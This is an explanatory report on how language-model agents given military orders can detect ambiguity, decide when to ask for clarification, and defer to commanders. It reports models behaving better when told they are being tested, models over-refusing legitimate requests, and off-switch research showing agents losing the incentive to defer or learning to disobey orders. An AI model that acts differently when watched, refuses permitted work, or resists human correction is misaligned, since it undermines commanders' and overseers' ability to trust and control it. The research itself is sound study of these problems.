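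Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29, and civilian deaths became the largest influence on 12 models. This is a problem for certifying an agent that infers intent, because the agent may behave better in an obvious test than in the field. The added sentence was unusually blunt, though, and a realistic exercise might have less effect.

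### Refusal is a different failure

A model may also refuse an order instead of following its wording or guessing its purpose. It often refuses because of the subject, even when the order is clear. Defense One reported that agents built on well-known models reject military commands "some 98 percent of the time", which would make them almost useless to an army.

The figure comes from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 221 questions rather than commands. US Army veterans wrote the questions to be realistic and common, but also likely to provoke a refusal. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, 98.2%. Among the 31 public models, DeepSeek R1 had the lowest, 25.8%.

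The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which one of them, Tyler Saltsman, founded. The company offers a military agent called WarClaw as an alternative to the big developers' products, so it benefits if those products look unusable. But they also reported an embarrassing result for their own company. EdgeRunner 20B, a military model it built on one of OpenAI's, refused 96.7% of the questions.

Other tests have found far fewer refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which covers subjects such as rules of engagement, recorded a refusal rate of at most 1.7%. Li and colleagues found rates between 0.7% and 18.4%. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since only the EdgeRunner team selected theirs to provoke refusals. A low rate can still matter, because the few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to involve serious subjects such as when to engage and how to treat detainees.

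Refusals are also a poor guide to whether an order is lawful. The three closed commercial models that Li and colleagues tested refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict but none of those set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence in them was comparable.

Removing commercial refusals, as Nichols proposes, can make a model worse at other tasks. FitzGerald and colleagues edited EdgeRunner 20B to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing. The share of questions it answered rose from 3% to 69.5%, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. When they raised the answer rate to 93%, performance fell by 14%. The refusal tests contained only requests that the company considered legitimate, so they do not show whether the edited model would still refuse an illegal order.

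The company used a language model to generate a second question set, which accidentally included many unanswerable questions. One asked for the known vulnerabilities of "the carrier's electromagnetic warfare suite" without identifying the carrier. Across the whole set, models declined to answer for lack of information in 0% to 12.4% of their responses, depending on the model. A sensible subordinate would have asked which carrier was meant, but the scoring had no category for responses that asked for clarification.

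## When is a question worth the delay?

An agent that never asked for clarification would sometimes do serious damage, but asking about every doubt would waste its commander's time. Under decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the agent should ask when it expects the answer to improve its choice enough to outweigh the delay and any other drawbacks of asking.

### The value of an answer

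The *value of information* is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. One measure, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, is the most the decision-maker should pay to find out. An answer that could not change the choice is worth nothing, so until a truck ignores the warnings, the agent at the bridge has no reason to ask which reading the commander meant.

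Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this idea into a procedure for language-model agents. The agent lists what the user might mean and gives each meaning a probability. For each action open to it, it averages the payoffs across those meanings, weighted by their probabilities. The best of these averages is the value of acting now. The agent then imagines each answer it might receive to a question, revises its probabilities as that answer would require, and finds the best action again. In symbols:

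VoI = Σ P(*y*) × V(after *y*) − V(now)

Here *y* is a possible answer, P(*y*) is its probability, and V is the expected value of the best available action. The agent should ask when VoI is greater than *c*, the value lost by asking.

A simpler design has the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues found that the best level changed with the task and the penalty for asking a question, so someone had to keep resetting it. A fixed level also ignores the stakes. They had agents guess an animal for 1 point and diagnose a disease for 10. The agent that calculated the value of information kept asking about the disease for several rounds after the fixed-level agent had stopped.

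Across all tests, the calculating agent matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worst when asking questions carried a heavy penalty. At the highest penalty in one test, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. This is a concern for military use because a commander in combat may have the least attention to spare for questions.

Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on ambiguous factual questions. For similar accuracy, agents that asked in order to reduce their uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as an agent that calculated the value of the answer. That agent also asked less when the user could easily correct it afterwards. At the bridge, the agent could reasonably send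 a drone to one end without asking, because the commander can redirect it, but this reasoning doesn't extend to firing a shot, which nobody can correct.

### The bridge in numbers

The payoffs below are invented only to show how the calculation works. The truck has ignored the warnings. The agent gives probability *p* to Reading A (turn traffic away) and 1 − *p* to Reading B (stop vehicles by force). It can also halt, which here means holding fire and keeping the convoy back until somebody decides.

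| What the agent does | Commander meant A | Commander meant B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on A | 10 | −40 |
| Acts on B | −100 | 10 |
| Halts | −8 | −8 |

The −40 stands for a truck reaching the convoy when the commander wanted it stopped, and the −100 stands for shooting people the commander wanted turned away.

Suppose *p* = 0.7. Acting on A is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5. Acting on B is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−100) = −67, and halting is worth −8. If the agent must decide alone, acting on A is the least bad option.

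Now suppose the agent can ask and is sure to get a correct answer in time. Asking carries a penalty of 2 for the commander's attention and the seconds lost. With the answer, the agent will act on the right reading, so asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The answer improves the outcome from −5 to 10, so the agent should ask whenever the penalty is below 15.

The more confident the agent is, the less it gains by asking. For any *p*, acting on A is worth 50*p* − 40, which exceeds 8 only when *p* is above 0.96, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 96% sure that the commander meant A. It should be more than 98% sure of B before opening fire without asking, because opening fire by mistake is worse than wrongly acting on A.

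These levels depend on the penalty for asking. If the commander were in a firefight and the penalty were 10, the agent would need to be only 80% sure of A to go ahead.

### When the answer may not arrive

Let *q* be the probability that an answer arrives in time. Jamming, distance or a busy commander could lower it. The value of asking depends on *q* and on what the agent does if no answer arrives in time.

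Suppose first that the agent may act on its best reading if no answer comes. If that reading is A, asking is worth 10*q* + (1 − *q*)(50*p* − 40) − 2. The agent loses 2 every time it asks but benefits only when an answer comes, so it should act without asking when *p* is above 1 − 0.04/*q*, which is 0.92 when *q* = 0.5.

If the agent must halt when it gets no reply, asking is worth 10*q* − 8(1 − *q*) − 2. At *q* = 0.5, that is −1, so acting on A is better than asking when *p* is above 0.78.

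When *q* = 0, asking a question wastes 2 points, so the choice is between acting on A and halting. Acting on A is better when *p* is above 0.64. The same threshold applies whenever *q* is below one in nine, because asking is then not worthwhile under either fallback.

| Chance of an answer in time (*q*) | Act on A unasked above this confidence, if silence allows the best reading | Act on A unasked above this confidence, if silence means halting |
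|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

### How a strict rule can discourage questions

As the middle row of the table shows, an agent that maximises expected value is less willing to ask if it must halt when it gets no answer, even though that rule sounds more cautious.

Suppose an agent is 85% sure of A and *q* = 0.5, so half its questions get an answer. Acting on A without asking is worth 2.5. Under the looser rule, the agent can use its best reading if no answer comes, so asking is worth 4.25 and it asks. It then has to guess in only half of such cases and is wrong in 7.5% of them overall. Under the strict rule, the agent must halt if no answer comes, so asking is worth −1 and it acts on A without asking. It is then wrong in 15% of cases, twice as often as under the looser rule, even though the strict rule was meant to make it safer.

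The effect is worse for Reading B. With *q* still at 0.5, the looser rule has the agent open fire without asking only when it is more than 96% sure that the commander wanted force. The strict rule lowers that threshold to 90%.

This happens because the strict rule applies only to an agent that has asked, so an agent that doesn't ask is still free to act. The remedy is to attach the halt to the doubtful action, so that the agent may not proceed without an answer, whether or not it has asked. At 85% confidence, the agent would then choose asking, worth −1, over halting at once, worth −8.

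Most language-model agents do not make a calculation like this before they act. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not lead ordinary agents to do so either. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above the low reasoning setting. But an agent could learn the habit in training. If developers scored agents on results while enforcing the strict rule, agents that acted without asking would often score higher.

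### How long to wait

So far, we have treated *q*, the chance of an answer, as a single number, but it grows as the agent waits, and so does the harm from the delay. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in software assistants that arranged meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. When an assistant had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming.

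The researchers then told the assistants to act alone after five minutes of silence. One mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Waiting forever and acting at a fixed deadline both failed because neither rule was based on how much harm a delay or a wrong decision would do.

The researchers solved this by planning a sequence of steps in advance. An assistant might ask the user, postpone the meeting once to allow more time for a reply, and take back the decision only if the user still had not replied. To compare sequences, the researchers took the expected quality of a decision made at each moment, subtracted a penalty for having waited until then, and averaged the result over the times when a reply might come.

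Similar reasoning applies at the bridge. At *p* = 0.7, an answer is worth 15 more than acting on A. If the answer has a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten seconds, waiting that long is worth 3, and the agent should wait if the loss from the delay is smaller than that. It can also reduce that loss by asking the convoy to slow down.

### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

The value of information also affects whether an agent will let a human stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the human, *U*, could be positive or negative. It can take the action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch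 the robot off.

A rational human who knows *U* will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. By waiting, the robot keeps every gain and avoids every loss. The advantage of waiting over its best alternative is:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch. A human pressing the switch is evidence that the action would have been a mistake by the robot's own standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

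The invented payoffs for the bridge show the same thing. At *p* = 0.7, an agent considering force against the truck can expect −67 from firing and −8 from halting. If it proposes to fire and waits for a reliable verdict, and getting that verdict doesn't lower the payoffs, it can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−8) = −2.6.

A clarifying question would be worth much more than that proposal. Its value would be 10 before accounting for the delay, because the commander could choose Reading A instead of only forbidding Reading B. If the control screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the commander can't tell the agent which reading to follow.

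### When deferring stops being the best choice

The result depends on the human being a good judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. They also calculated the advantage of waiting for a human who makes mistakes, assuming the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve. The robot gains from waiting in proportion to its uncertainty and to how closely the human's decisions follow the true value of the action, and it loses in proportion to how good or bad it expects the action to be and how often the human will overrule it.

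A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing from letting the human decide, and will defer only to a human who never errs. "The Off-Switch Game" concludes that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Military buyers should therefore worry about an agent that reports 99% confidence in every reading of an order, even if its readings are usually right.

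Later work has loosened other assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave) shows that small changes to the game can remove the incentive to defer, such as letting the human make mistakes, playing more than once, or having feedback use up time or other resources. Feedback from a commander in battle always does. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) considers rival systems that would each wait for human approval if the other were absent. If each expects the other to act first, it can lose the advantage by waiting, so both may act without asking.

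When the agent knows things that the human does not, always deferring can be a mistake, even if the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code that will delete some files. Only the human knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Running modern code on the old system crashes the computer, while running old code on the new one does little harm. The best average payoff is 1 if the assistant always waits for permission, but 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and waits for permission only when the code is modern.

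Drones over the bridge may show the agent that there are children in the truck, which the commander cannot see. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. The agent should therefore include what it has seen in its question: "The truck has ignored two warnings and there are children in the back. Do I hold fire?" Passing on only part of the information is less reliable. In some versions of the game they study, limited communication meant that the best strategy had the agent defer less.

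A deeper objection is that the agent itself may be flawed. Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), argues that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, which is also when a guarantee that relies on the agent's correct beliefs may fail. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Carey's argument, suggests looking for guarantees that need only one small, verified part of the system to work. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people want. Uncertainty gives a well-built agent a reason to ask, but a weapon should also have a stop command that works whatever the agent believes.

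### Should the agent ever overrule an order?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a related choice. A human gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot learns from the orders what the human values, and for each one decides whether to obey or to do what it thinks the human would prefer.

If a robot's model of a human is correct, inferring the human's preferences is at least as good as obeying every order, and better if the human sometimes makes mistakes. The robot gains this advantage only by disobeying some orders. In simulations, it disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

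If the model leaves out something the human cares about, however, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that obeys every order. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much less harmful. The robot obeyed more than it should have but still did better than one that always obeyed. An agent at the bridge whose model covered convoys and trucks but not relations with the local population might mistake an order to hold fire for a tactical error.

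Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model is sound. The robot obeys its first ten or so orders and checks whether, judging from each order alone, it would have chosen the same action. If the model is sound, the robot's choices should nearly always match the orders. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually learn when to disobey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

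Their robot could not ask a question. An agent that can reach its commander should treat disagreement with an order as a reason to ask, because either the human has made a mistake or the agent has failed to understand. The advice to "err on the side of obedience" also gives less guidance when an order has two readings, since the agent could claim to be obeying whichever one it followed.

### What the sums leave out

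The bridge calculation gives precise answers because it uses precise payoffs, but those payoffs are invented. No army has an agreed figure for a dead family or a delayed convoy, and the results are sensitive to the figures chosen. If the penalty for wrongly holding fire were 400 instead of 40, the agent would have to be 99.5% sure of Reading A before skipping the question, up from 96%. Commanders could still use the method to see which assumptions matter, as long as they don't treat the output as a measurement.

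The probabilities are no more reliable. An agent is *well calibrated* if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Dong and colleagues found the models they tested reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases, where mistakes mattered more. Suppose the agent at the bridge reports 97% confidence in A but is right in only 80% of such cases. It will go ahead without asking because it expects to score 8.5 points on average, but it will actually average 0, compared with 8 if it had asked.

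Both methods for language models also look only one question ahead, so they may undervalue a question like "Who can authorise force here?" The answer gives no information about the truck, but it tells the agent whom to ask next. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a language model to play the user, and real people may answer less helpfully.

The commander may answer wrongly after mishearing the question, looking at the wrong truck or pressing the wrong button. If 5% of answers are wrong, the value of asking at *p* = 0.7 falls from 8 to 3.4. If 10% are wrong, an answer of "use force" still leaves a 21% chance that the commander meant the opposite, and the agent would do better to halt than to fire. It could instead repeat the instruction back and ask for confirmation, as soldiers do on the radio. This second exchange is worth the delay when the first answer permits something irreversible.

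The calculation cannot account for legal duties. Suppose stopping the truck when the commander wanted force were worth 1,000 instead of 10. At *p* = 0.7, opening fire would then be worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 100 = 230, and the agent would shoot even though it thought the commander probably wanted it to hold fire. With a large enough benefit, the same arithmetic would justify firing on people the agent knew to be civilians, which is illegal whatever the benefit.

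*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a formal alternative in which shutdown commands take strict priority over every other task, so no amount of success elsewhere could outweigh them. Designers could treat the law of war the same way by ruling out unlawful actions before the agent calculates anything. A duty to ask would work similarly. The US Army trains soldiers to insist on clarification of unclear orders that may involve a crime, and an agent held to that standard would have to ask about the truck at 97% confidence as well as at 70%.

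## Can a language model tell that an order is ambiguous?

The bridge calculations started with two readings of the order and a probability for each. A real agent gets only the sentence "Keep the bridge clear until the convoy is across" and has to find the readings itself. Researchers have developed several ways for language models to do this, most of which beat guessing by a modest margin. They tend to fail when the model comes up with only one reading.

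### Asking the model outright

The simplest method is to show the model the order and ask whether it is ambiguous. If the answer is yes, the agent at the bridge looks for a question to ask the commander.

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of whether language models can recognize ambiguity. It used about 12,000 questions covering eight kinds of ambiguity, such as words with two meanings, unclear pronouns, and missing places or dates. ChatGPT, the best of the five models tested, averaged 54.25%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The smaller models called most questions ambiguous, including clear ones. Telling ChatGPT to reason step by step raised its score by only three points.

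ChatGPT did worst on requests that contradicted themselves, with 38% accuracy. In most of its errors on these requests, it treated the contradictory request as clear. An agent with that weakness might not notice that an order to close the bridge and keep every crossing open to refugees contradicts itself.

A model can also notice an ambiguity but ask about the wrong thing. Human judges found only about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful. When a request lacked a detail, the unhelpful questions were most often about something else in the request. At the bridge, this would mean asking "Which convoy?" when there is only one.

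Newer models do somewhat better. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) tested three of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on trivia questions, questions about images and database requests. It used a measure called AUROC, which is how often a method scores an ambiguous request higher than a clear one. Asking the models directly averaged about 58%, while guessing gets 50%. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that even a model that recognises an ambiguity when asked about it rarely asks the user to clarify.

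### Comparing several readings

Nahum and colleagues got better results by having the model spell out what a request might mean:

1. The model rewrites the request in several ways, each of which settles the doubt differently.
2. It groups the rewrites that mean the same thing.
3. A program works out each group's share of the rewrites, *p*, and combines the shares into the *entropy*, a measure of how much the rewrites disagree:

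H = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

Suppose the model rewrites the bridge order ten times. Seven versions tell the agent to turn traffic away, and three tell it to stop vehicles by force. The entropy is 0.88 bits. It would be 0 if all ten versions agreed and 1 if they split evenly. The designers choose the entropy level above which the agent treats an order as ambiguous.

The model has to group the readings carefully. If it grouped "stop vehicles" and "turn vehicles away" together, the entropy would fall to zero and no longer reflect the doubt about force. The shares can also mislead, because a model may list a far-fetched reading as often as a likely one. One version of the method therefore has the model estimate how plausible each reading is.

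Earlier methods also had the model answer every rewrite, and a program then compared the answers. Nahum and colleagues argue that this step confuses the ambiguity of a request with the limits of the model's knowledge. Suppose the agent knows only one way to stop a truck, parking a vehicle across the road. It would plan the same action under both readings, so comparing the plans would not reveal the ambiguity. When the researchers kept the rewrites fixed and had a smaller model answer them, detection on the trivia questions got worse by up to 4.2 points, although the questions were just as ambiguous.

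Their method averaged 63.34%, compared with 60.85% for the best method that used answers, and the models generated far less text. But 63% is still weak, because given one ambiguous request and one clear one, the method would rank them in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

Another problem can arise when a model rewords a request to see whether its answers change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that the model must interpret a request to reword it, and may settle on one reading without showing that it has done so. An agent might reword the bridge order as "Turn back all traffic until the convoy has crossed". None of the answers it then compared would involve force, however many there were.

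Their remedy is to make small mechanical changes to the request, such as swapping in a dictionary synonym or adding "Hey, so" at the start. If the answers change anyway, the request is probably ambiguous. On one set of questions about photographs, this approach scored 71%, while rewording by a model scored 64%. Across four sets of questions, the best mechanical method averaged 63% to 64% for each model family, compared with 57% to 59% for the strongest alternative. All the models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they are closer in size to what a drone might carry than to what a headquarters would use.

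### Is the doubt about the order?

The agent at the bridge may be unsure whether the commander allows force, what the truck is carrying, and whether a ground vehicle can block the road in time. Only the question about force concerns the order. The agent could address the other two without asking the commander, by sending a drone to look more closely at the truck and choosing an easier place to block the road. If the agent reports only "60% confident", that figure doesn't distinguish between these problems, so the agent may ask the commander something it could have checked, or keep watching the truck when it should ask.

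In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, June 2026), the agent reports two numbers at every step. The first is its confidence that its next action will help. The second is how incomplete the request seems, from 0 if there is only one correct interpretation to 1 if critical details are missing. If the second number is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. At the bridge, the agent could be very confident about sending a drone to watch the road and still rate the order's incompleteness at 0.8, so it would have to ask about force.

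Matsnev tested this in two simulated settings, an online shop and a household described in text. Half the tasks were missing details, so "put a clean mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted 100 tasks with each method in each setting. The simpler of two rival methods had the agent report a single confidence score at each step, and the other also let it look back at its earlier scores.

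The table gives the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of incomplete tasks the agent asked about with the share of its requests for clarification that were necessary. Half of the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that asked about every task would get the score in the last row.

| Method | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.39 | 0.18 |
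| One confidence score, with earlier scores kept | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the two doubts clearly helped. Matsnev reports that it improved F1 on household tasks by 73% over the single score and by 36% over the version that kept earlier scores. But F1 doesn't count the times an agent correctly stays quiet because a request is complete, so an agent that always asks scores too well. Across all decisions, the new method was right about 68% of the time in the household and 49% in the shop, where it did no better than a coin toss.

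GPT-5.1's results varied widely with the setting. In the household, it asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete tasks, and 94% of its requests were necessary. In the shop, it asked on only 11%, and most of its requests were unnecessary.

The results also depended on the threshold at which the agent had to ask. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete household tasks that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 got its best household score at 0.75. An army that replaced one model with another would therefore have to set the threshold again.

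The extra reporting also slightly lowered the completion rate. Across all the models and settings, agents completed 28.6% of tasks with the simplest method and 27.0% with the new one. Matsnev found that some agents reasoned so much about whether the request was complete that they neglected the task. Agents were also overconfident, with GPT-5.1's stated confidence consistently higher than its success rate.

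The gaps in these incomplete tasks, such as "put a mug somewhere", may have been easier to spot than the ambiguity in an order like "keep the bridge clear", which sounds complete.

### Choosing the most informative question

An agent that has found several readings must decide what to ask. One approach is to choose the question with the greatest *expected information gain*, which is the amount by which the agent can expect the answer to reduce its uncertainty:

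Gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Here H is again the entropy of the possible readings. With a 70% chance of Reading A (turn traffic away) and a 30% chance of Reading B (stop vehicles by force), H starts at 0.88 bits. The answer to "If a vehicle ignores the warnings, do I stop it by force?" would show which reading is correct, so the question's gain is the full 0.88 bits. The answer to "Do you want the bridge kept clear?" would be yes under either reading, so that question's gain is zero.

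"Do you expect truck bombs?" falls in between. If the commander would say yes 80% of the time when they meant B and 20% of the time when they meant A, the expected gain is 0.24 bits. A yes would leave the agent less certain than before, because it would raise the chance of B from 30% to 63%, which is closer to an even split. Unlike the value of information, this measure does not reflect the stakes.

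An agent cannot do this calculation for every goal a person might have. Deng, Li and colleagues (June 2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to approximate it. In training, the model asked a simulated user questions and received a reward when an answer raised the probability it assigned to what the user wanted. The reward was zero if it asked nothing and could be negative if it asked an unhelpful question. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, so vague ones received little reward.

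The researchers trained the model on 500 recorded attempts at customer-service tasks for a shop. They then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, a type not included in its training. Five other models carried out the tasks. On average, they completed 23.6% of the tasks with no clarification, 23.0% when a larger model without this training asked the questions, and 27.3% when the trained model asked them. The trained model asked 1.2 questions per task, compared with 2.6 for the larger one.

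The gain of 3.7 percentage points is small, but clarification could not have helped at least one of the agents much more. Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of tasks with vague requests, 17.8% when the trained model asked questions, and only 18.0% when it had the full request from the start, so most of its failures were not caused by ambiguity.

Training was less successful when Deng and colleagues based the reward on another language model's rating of each question, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell to 13.2%. A military developer who rewarded questions for sounding sensible could likewise make an agent worse.

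The trained model asks its question only after the agent has tried something and seen the result. Trying first is fine if the agent has looked up the wrong order number, but at the bridge, an agent should not have to fire a shot to find out that its instructions were unclear. The training also requires someone to record what each user really wanted. An army could collect these records in exercises by having commanders write down what they meant before the agent sees the order.

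### Keeping every plausible action

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that keeps a set of plausible actions, large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were among the first to use it with robots that take orders in ordinary language. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. Engineers collect sample orders and record the action that the person really wanted in each case. Ren and colleagues used 400.
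2. For each order, a language model lists four possible actions and gives a confidence to each of them and to a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
3. The engineers calculate an error score for each sample, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. They then choose a cut-off, *q*, that covers the share of samples they want to get right. For a target of 85% with 400 samples, the basic method sets *q* at the 341st smallest score.
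4. When a new order arrives, the robot keeps every action whose confidence is at least 1 − *q*. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose *q* is 0.8, so the agent at the bridge keeps every action in which it has at least 20% confidence. It gives 60% to warning the driver and reporting the truck, 25% to opening fire, and 15% to everything else. It keeps the first two, so it asks the commander which one to take.

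If ε is the failure rate the engineers will accept, the method guarantees that:

P(the right action is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new order comes from the same source as the samples, its error score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st lowest of the 400 sample scores is therefore about 85%.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last options on the list whatever they were. KnowNo still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used a better model.

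They also tested KnowNo on real robots. In an office kitchen, for example, a person might say "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot completed 76% of its tasks with KnowNo and 51% when it never asked for help. A simpler method completed about as many tasks as KnowNo but needed help more often. Across the experiments, KnowNo reduced the help robots needed by 10% to 24%.

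### Why the guarantee fails in war

The guarantee holds only on average across orders, so an agent could meet an 85% target by getting every routine order right and most of the orders about force wrong. To prevent this, engineers would need a separate set of samples about force, and probably a much stricter target. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 samples, because with fewer the method keeps every option and the agent always asks.

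A more serious problem is that the method requires new orders to come from the same source as the samples. Suppose an army collects its samples in exercises where commanders nearly always want traffic turned away. The enemy then starts using truck bombs, and commanders begin to mean something different by the same words. The agent still gives a 90% probability to turning the truck away, so it drops the other options and goes ahead without asking. The method includes no check for whether the samples are out of date.

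If one order in five came from a new situation that the agent always misread, its failure rate would rise from 15% to 32%, while its designers still believed it was 15%. Civilian robots face the same problem when they move to a new building, but a military agent also has an enemy who may create unfamiliar situations to confuse it.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction, and scores each sample mission by the model's worst error at any step. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) and *When Environments Shift* (2026) use robust conformal prediction, which allows for some difference between the samples and the real world. Robust methods usually assume a limit on how much conditions will change, and keep more options to allow for that change. An army would have to choose the limit before the war, and the enemy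 would have a strong incentive to change conditions by more than that.

KnowNo also relies on an accurate description of the scene and a correct answer from the person. If the agent misidentifies an ambulance as a truck in its camera images, the commander will choose between actions meant for a truck.

### When the model finds only one reading

An order can be ambiguous without the model being able to tell. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes the readings that a request allows from those that a particular model can reach. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" and have no reason to ask which film the user meant.

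The researchers tested four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5. Larger models generally gave more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving them all.

Tang and colleagues test which answers a model can reach by having it list as many as it can. For each one, the model writes a more precise question that should have only that answer, then answers the new question several times. If it keeps giving the same answer, the method counts that answer as reachable. This removes many invented alternatives, but it cannot add a reading that the model never listed, and a model that is consistently wrong will still pass.

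Tang and colleagues recommend that a model answer if it can reach only one reading and ask if it can reach several. This makes sense for trivia, because a model that can identify only one film has nothing to ask about. For a weapon, the rule would permit action in the most dangerous case, when the agent has missed a reading. If the agent at the bridge had generated only Reading B, all ten of its rewrites would mention force and their entropy would be zero. No question would have any expected information gain, and the agent would report that the order was complete. KnowNo's "option not listed here" could help, but only if the model assigned it enough confidence to keep it in the prediction set.

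The model may overlook a possible meaning even when it has the knowledge needed to recognize it. When Chen and colleagues tested their method with one model on questions about photographs, the method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions. In 154 of those, it was unclear what a word referred to. The model sometimes settled on the most noticeable person or object and kept giving much the same answer. Lord Lucan's order at Balaclava was ambiguous in a similar way, because it didn't make clear which guns it meant.

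An agent cannot reliably find this kind of ambiguity by checking its own interpretation, so the check has to come from outside the agent. A backbrief to a person could expose the ambiguity. A fixed form for orders could also expose it, because a program could request the level of force whenever that field was blank, even if the model had classified the order as clear.

### Few tests use military orders

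Most of this evidence comes from tasks involving trivia, photographs, databases, shopping and customer service. Ren and colleagues ran the tests closest to a military order, using robots that moved blocks, sorted toy food and cleared kitchen counters. None of these experiments involved commands to drones or instructions in an emergency.

No published test appears to measure whether language models notice ambiguity in military orders. Drinkall observed in 2025 that few benchmarks systematically assessed how models behave in military decisions. Neither Drinkall's simulation nor WARBENCH included ambiguous orders.

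Ambiguity could be easier to detect in real orders, because armies use standard formats, or harder, because much of an order's meaning comes from outside its text, such as how the unit handled the last bridge. An army could find out by having several officers each write down what an order means before the commander explains it. If their versions would lead to different actions, the order is ambiguous, and a good detector should flag it.

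## Do agents ask when they should, and can they be trained to?

An agent that detects an ambiguity in an order may still act without asking. In tests on civilian tasks, language models often act on an unclear request and fill in the gaps themselves. A short instruction or training can make them ask far more often, but either can also lead them to ask unnecessary questions.

### Noticing without asking

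*Knowing but Not Showing* compared how often ten older models recognized ambiguous questions with how often they asked for clarification. The test used 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous in the way that "Who played Annie?" is, since several films have had an Annie. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the same models almost never asked for clarification. Anthropic's Claude models asked the most, in about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

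The true gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The models had been told to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent ability to recognize ambiguity was just a tendency to label questions ambiguous.

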